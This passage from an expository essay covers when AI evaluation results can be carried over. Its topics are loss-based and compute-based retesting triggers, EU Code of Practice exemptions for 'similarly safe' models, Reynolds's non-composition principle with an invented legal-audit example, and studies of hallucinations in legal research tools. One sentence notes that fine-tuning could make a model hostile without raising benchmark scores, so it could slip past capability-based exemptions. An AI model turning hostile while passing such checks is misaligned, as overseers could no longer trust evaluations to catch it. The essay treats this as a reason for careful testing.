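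The measure also has a short record. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found from OpenAI's figures for 13 models that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on the measure, although they are nearly three years apart. Their scores on Epoch's index differ by 27 points. Thezvi also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it.

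Kaplan's figures show that an unchanged loss is no reason to skip testing, because a model whose loss has not fallen may still be far more capable than its predecessors. The figures are much weaker evidence against treating a large fall in loss as a reason to stop and test before going on. Pachocki's warning about the 0.70 range requires only this use of loss as a sign, and his mention of "other measurements" allows for a sign that covers reinforcement learning.

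### When may old results stand?

Regulators and developers have to decide which new builds need full testing even though these disputes are unsettled. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In outline, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm, or know of any difference between the models that would increase the risk. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks.

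The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a developer can use this status to avoid testing by independent outside evaluators, provided the reference model "has already been shown to comply with the Code". The code also exempts such a model from the duty to publish summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. METR (2025) included a section on these models in its template for developers' safety frameworks.

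The benchmark condition treats low capability as a sign of safety. That is sensible for a risk such as help with building a weapon, because a less capable model is less able to help. It works badly for conduct, because fine-tuning like that of Betley and colleagues could make a model hostile without raising any capability score. The condition about known differences should catch such a case, but only if somebody has looked for differences.

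The size of the margin matters too. Suppose a developer compares two identical models on ten independent benchmarks and allows the new one to score up to two standard errors higher on each. The new model will exceed the margin on at least one benchmark about a fifth of the time. A wider margin would avoid these false alarms but miss real increases. Small increases can also add up. If each version scores one point more than the last, the tenth is nine points above the first, so developers should compare a new build with the last one that outsiders fully tested, not just with its immediate predecessor.

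Developers have used other triggers, several of them based on *effective compute*, computing power adjusted for better training methods. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, called for tests at every doubling. Google DeepMind's, in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. If error follows the power law in the earlier example, an error of 0.32 would fall to about 0.30 after a doubling, 0.28 after a fourfold increase and 0.27 after a sixfold one. It isn't obvious that an old result stops being informative at any of these points, and if an ability improves steeply with compute, the result could stop being informative before compute has doubled.

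The time-based triggers handled reinforcement learning better. Eleven months passed between the releases of GPT-4o and o3, so either the three-month or the six-month rule would have required new tests in between, even though the loss had hardly changed. OpenAI's April 2025 framework dropped the fixed multiple. It covers every new frontier model the company plans to release, but covers incremental updates and compressed copies only if their capabilities have increased unexpectedly, so someone has to run at least a quick test on every build to check.

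Customers cannot apply these rules to a silent update, because they do not know when it happens, but they can give the service the same fifty problems every week and keep the answers. If the weekly score has stayed between 38 and 42 for three months and then drops to 31, the build or the way the company serves it has probably changed, and customers should stop relying on the old results until they have run a fuller test.

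## How to join projections and report them

A claim about an AI model at work usually goes beyond the model's test results in several ways. Suppose a law firm buys an AI research tool because its underlying model did well on a legal benchmark. The firm is projecting from the benchmark's questions to its own clients' problems, from a bare model to a product that searches a legal database, and from the date of the test to the months ahead. It may also be counting on its lawyers to catch the tool's mistakes. Different people will have studied these steps at different times, and the firm has to work out whether their findings can be combined.

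In *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, Brett Reynolds argues that good evidence for every step is not enough. Write C₁ for an inference from one set of cases to a second, C₂ for an inference from the second set to a third, and C₂ ∘ C₁ for the combined inference from the first set to the third. If Warr(C) means that C has enough support for its intended use, then:

Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

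The crossed arrow means "does not imply". Reynolds calls this the *non-composition principle*. A combined inference can fail because the two studies are about different things, or because the studies are about the same thing but their results do not combine.

### Studies of different things

Suppose one study finds that a model correctly answers 90 per cent of legal questions when it receives the relevant text, and another finds that lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in an assistant's drafts. Multiplying the model's 10 per cent error rate by the 1 per cent that lawyers miss gives one faulty memo in a thousand. That estimate can be far too low even if both studies are correct, because neither measured how often the assistant's search overlooks a case that a court would have to follow. If this happens for a fifth of requests, one memo in five is wrong, and nothing alerts the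 lawyers because the remaining citations are all genuine.

To detect such gaps, Reynolds describes the end of one step and the start of the next under five headings, or *fields*, and compares them:

| Field | Benchmark study | Firm's study |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One build of a model | The model, database, prompts and lawyers' review together |
| Population | New questions from the same templates | Two kinds of request from the firm's records |
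| Conditions | The benchmark's prompt, tools and scoring | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Correct answers | Defects left in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

None of the fields in the two columns match, though people might describe both columns as "how well the model does legal tasks". The firm needs separate evidence for each difference. For the outcome, it would have to show how benchmark accuracy relates to defects in memos, and expressing both as percentages does not show that.

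"Good at legal reasoning" cannot connect the two studies by itself, because it is a dispositional predicate that specifies no cases, conditions or outcome. Anyone who uses it to connect them has to say which observable results it predicts and then check those results.

### Studies that match but do not combine

Even when all five fields match, the assumptions behind one step have to hold in the other, including assumptions about which features of a case change the result. The combined claim also has to account for the uncertainty in each step and any dependence between them.

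Suppose two assistants draft memos for the same 100 requests, and the same lawyers review all the drafts. System A has the higher benchmark score and makes fewer mistakes. The lawyers catch 43 of the 50 defects, or 86 per cent, so we might expect 14 per cent of each system's defects to remain:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 40 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 5 | 38 |
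| Remaining defects predicted from the pooled rate | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Actual remaining defects | 5 | 2 |

The prediction ranks A first, but after review B has fewer defects. If review adds no defects of its own, the correct calculation is:

P(final defect | system) = P(draft defect | system) × P(reviewers miss it | draft defect, system)

This gives 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 for A and 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 for B. The pooled calculation uses 0.14 as the last factor for both, which is safe only if a defect is equally likely to survive review whichever system wrote the draft. Statisticians call this *conditional independence* and write it Z ⊥ S | D, where S is the system, D is whether the draft has a defect and Z is whether the final memo has one. Here the condition fails badly, because reviewers miss half of A's defects and a twentieth of B's.

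Reynolds suggests how this could happen. The better system may fail mostly by omitting cases, which reviewers rarely notice, while the weaker one invents citations, which they easily catch. Suppose reviewers catch every invented citation and miss every omission. Then A had five defects of each type, and B had 38 invented citations and two omissions. If we predict the two types separately, we get the right answer for both systems. But we can do this only if whoever scored the drafts recorded the type of each defect, because a total hides the mix of types, just as the steady averages hid large changes on individual questions.

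The pooled prediction would still have been wrong if it had included the uncertainty in the catch rate. A catch rate of 86 per cent based on 50 defects has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the prediction for A becomes 0.4 to 2.4 remaining defects, which still excludes the actual figure of 5. Dependence between the studies is harder to detect from the numbers. If one person scored the drafts in both studies and overlooked omitted cases each time, the two results would agree and both would look too good.

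### Composition, convergence and replacement

Two studies can both support a decision without forming a chain. Reynolds distinguishes three relations between them:

- In *composition*, the result of one study is an input to the other. If a firm tests several assistants and finds that benchmark scores predict defective drafts, and that defective drafts predict defective final memos, it can combine the two findings, subject to the conditions above.
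- In *convergence*, separate studies bear on the same claim, but neither uses the other's result. An expert's assessment and a benchmark might both suggest that a model reasons well. Their agreement is worth less if both used the same source material.
- In *replacement*, direct evidence makes the earlier study unnecessary. A firm that measures defects in its own reviewed memos can decide whether to use the assistant without knowing whether the model has any general legal ability.

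The phrase "benchmark plus local testing" could describe any of these. If the local result would support the decision equally well without the benchmark, the benchmark is not part of a chain. A firm that tests only one assistant cannot show that benchmark scores predict the assistant's defects, because the score is the same for every request.

### An invented legal audit

Reynolds illustrates the method with an employment-law group in Ontario. The data are invented, so they show how an audit reaches its verdicts but provide no evidence about any real product. The group wants an assistant to draft one-page memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed employee should get. A lawyer will check every memo line by line.

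The firm develops its prompts and scoring rules on older files, then tests the assistant on 200 later requests of each kind. Before anyone sees a draft, two lawyers independently list the authorities each memo must cite, then settle their disagreements. The assistant writes two drafts for each request, one after an ordinary search and one after someone inserts similar but irrelevant cases near the top of the search results. Different lawyers review the two drafts, and scorers who do not know which is which check the memos before and after review. A memo is defective if it contains a citation that does not lead to a source, cites a passage that does not support its point, or omits a listed authority.

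The firm also fixes its standard in advance. A claim is *supported* if the firm can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of final memos are defective, and if no broken citation survives review. It is *defeated* if the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is above 3 per cent, or if any broken citation survives. Otherwise it is *unresolved*.

| Request and search | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound on final rate | Broken citations left | Verdict |
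|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |
| Later model or database | None tested | None tested | None | None tested | Unresolved |

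The bound of 2.35 per cent is the defect rate at which the firm would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing at most one defective memo in 200. A second defective memo would raise the bound to 3.11 per cent and change the verdict to "unresolved". Eight further memos without a defect would bring the bound back below 3 per cent, but adding cases until the assistant passes would defeat the purpose of a fixed rule. The firm should respond to an unresolved verdict by planning a larger test, and should not treat it as a near miss or a pass.

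The standard is strict, since even an assistant with a true defect rate of 1 per cent would have at most a 40 per cent chance of meeting it with 200 memos. Finding no broken citations in 200 is weaker evidence than it looks, because that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 per cent.

The results also show why the firm had to measure review separately for each kind of request. After ordinary searches, review cut the number of defective memos from 38 to 1 on termination clauses, but only from 52 to 18 on notice periods. With one pooled rate, the firm would have expected about 8 defective memos on termination clauses and 11 on notice periods. It would then have rejected the use for termination clauses, which met its standard, and underestimated the danger of the use for notice periods.

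The audit gives no verdict that the firm could act on for two projections. Testing a single assistant cannot show whether the developer's benchmark score predicts local defects. The data also cannot show whether the firm should adopt the assistant, because that depends on how much of the lawyers' time it saves, what other options the firm has, and why the firm chose 3 per cent.

### Legal tools that promised no hallucinations

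Companies have made claims with a missing step of this kind. By 2024 the main American suppliers of legal research were selling tools based on *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model with the user's question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said relying on its trusted content avoided hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that no company had published evidence for such claims, and tested three of the tools.

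They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them before the test, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as *hallucinated* if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, and as *incomplete* if it failed to answer the question or cited nothing for its main points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
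|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Access to a database did help, since GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 per cent of the questions without one. But the last column makes Ask Practical Law AI look better than it is, because the tool left most questions without a complete answer. About 45 per cent of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 21 per cent for Lexis+ AI.

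The advertisements started from the fact that one part of the product searched a reliable database, and ended with a claim about the product's answers. The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. Lexis+ AI responded with a link to a real decision by another judge. On a narrow reading of "hallucination-free", that citation qualifies, because the case it links to exists. As the preprint points out, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also qualify. In Reynolds's terms, the outcome changed from "the link works" to "the answer is right", and nobody had studied how the two were related.

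The measured error rates have to be projected as carefully as the advertised claims. Magesh and colleagues deliberately made their questions hard, and they say the rates do not estimate how often the tools err on lawyers' ordinary questions. Errors on hard questions can refute a claim of perfection, but they cannot establish the true error rate. The tools also changed during the study. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) notes that the tools dated from May 2024, and LLRX advised readers in April 2026 to treat the findings with caution for the same reason. The findings are not a sound basis for estimating a current product's error rate.

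### What the principle adds to validity theory

Educational testers broke such arguments into steps long before anyone tested language models. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use test scores, not of the test itself. Whether an interpretation holds for other people and settings is always an empirical question. In *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments* (1996), Crooks, Kane and Cohen divided an assessment into a chain of eight links, from giving students the tasks to the effects of the final decision. They argued that the weakest link limits the whole chain, so strengthening the others may be wasted effort or even do harm. For example, stricter standardisation can make scores more consistent but less informative about tasks outside the test.

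Crooks and colleagues meant their chain to complement *argument-based validity*, which Michael Kane described in 1992 and set out again at length in 2013. In Kane's approach, anyone who proposes to interpret or use a score states every inference and assumption that leads to the conclusion, then checks whether each is plausible. More ambitious claims need more support, and showing that an interpretation is sound does not show that a particular use of it is justified. *Validation of educational assessments* describes four inferences in Kane's scheme: from a performance to a score, from single scores to an overall result, from the test to real life, and from there to a decision.

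Researchers brought these ideas to AI benchmarks in 2025. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53 per cent of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 17 per cent of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. The exact percentages depend on judgement, since reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately, but the articles clearly gave too little evidence. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues also proposed a framework that year for matching each evaluation to the claims it can support. It allows for claims made by people who did not run the test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposed a three-layer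 model of how validity failures compound in automated evaluation.

A critic could say that the non-composition principle adds nothing. Kane already requires the whole argument to be coherent and complete, so an argument with a gap between two steps fails by his standard. Reynolds accepts that argument-based validity has room for the principle, but replies that talk of a weakest link assumes the links form a chain. That assumption is reasonable when one organisation designs an exam and decides how to use it, but much less safe when a developer, a software company and a law firm run separate studies and somebody combines them later.

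The critic is right about the theory, but the principle is useful in practice because it corrects a natural misreading of the chain metaphor. In the example of systems A and B, someone looking for the weakest link would try to improve one of the two studies, but a larger study of either draft defects or the pooled catch rate would lead to the same wrong ranking. The five fields are also easier to apply than a general demand for coherence. *The interpretation-use argument* mentions the criticism that Kane's approach is too flexible to be practical, and a fixed list of things to compare partly addresses it.

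Evaluators can miss problems even when they use the list. All five fields matched for A and B, so only someone who knew that reviewers overlook omitted cases would have suspected a problem. They can also fill in every field and still rely on a poor answer key, or keep narrowing a failed claim until it passes. Nobody has yet shown that people who use the audit make better decisions. Reynolds proposes testing this by comparing evaluations with and without it.

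### Audits of models that keep changing

The full audit takes a lot of lawyers' time. Two lawyers each have to list the authorities for all 400 requests, and others have to review 800 drafts. If each list takes half an hour, the lists alone take 400 hours, and the supplier may replace the model before the lawyers finish.

Reynolds replies that after an update, the firm needs to repeat only the steps the update affects. It can keep its requests, lists and scoring rules, and needs only new drafts, reviews and scores. A small firm can do less. It can check some closed files, run the assistant alongside ordinary work without using its memos, and record every error it finds, but it should then authorise a narrower use. If the supplier will not keep a build available or say what has changed, the firm may have to accept that the planned use is impractical.

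This answer works well for the lists, which remain usable. It is less convincing for the reviews, which the firm has to repeat because a new model may make different types of mistakes, as system A did. Reusing requests is also limited because, as Magesh and colleagues point out, they could test the commercial tools only by sending their questions to the suppliers, who could then correct those errors without solving the underlying problem. A firm should therefore replace some of its requests each time. Triggers like those developers use for retesting can help it decide when a full repeat is worth the cost, but for a cheap tool that is updated often and has serious consequences, the cost may exceed the benefit. That is a reason to restrict the tool's use, and it does not make the old results more relevant to the new build.

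### A model report

Reports of such tests can easily become too long to use. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) draws on a review that extracted 730 recommendations about AI evaluation from 52 studies, and Reynolds's form has thirteen fields. A reader deciding whether to rely on a claim can manage with fewer fields. The report below uses the invented results for termination clauses.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
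| Claim | Fewer than 3 per cent of final memos are defective. |
| Tested cases | 200 requests about termination clauses, one from each client file, all later than the files the firm used for development. |
| Target | Other requests in English about termination clauses under Ontario law that include the relevant dates and facts, with the same model build, database, prompts and line-by-line review. |
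| Evidence | 38 defective drafts and 1 defective final memo; 95 per cent upper bound 2.35 per cent; no broken citations in the final memos. |
| Rivals excluded | "Review removes invented citations but leaves many omissions": scorers checked every memo against independent lists. "The assistant succeeds only on the files used to develop it": the firm tested it on later ones. |
| Rivals still open | "The defect rate exceeds 3 per cent when the search returns irrelevant cases": 2 defective memos in 200, upper bound 3.11 per cent. |
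| Not covered | Drafts that no lawyer has reviewed, other offices, and questions about notice periods, where the claim failed. |
| What reopens the claim | A new model build or database; a change to the prompts or the review; a new type of request; a broken citation in any final memo. |

The report omits the developer's benchmark score because the claim does not depend on it. A firm that had tested ten assistants and found that those with higher scores produced fewer defective memos could add the score as evidence about an eleventh.
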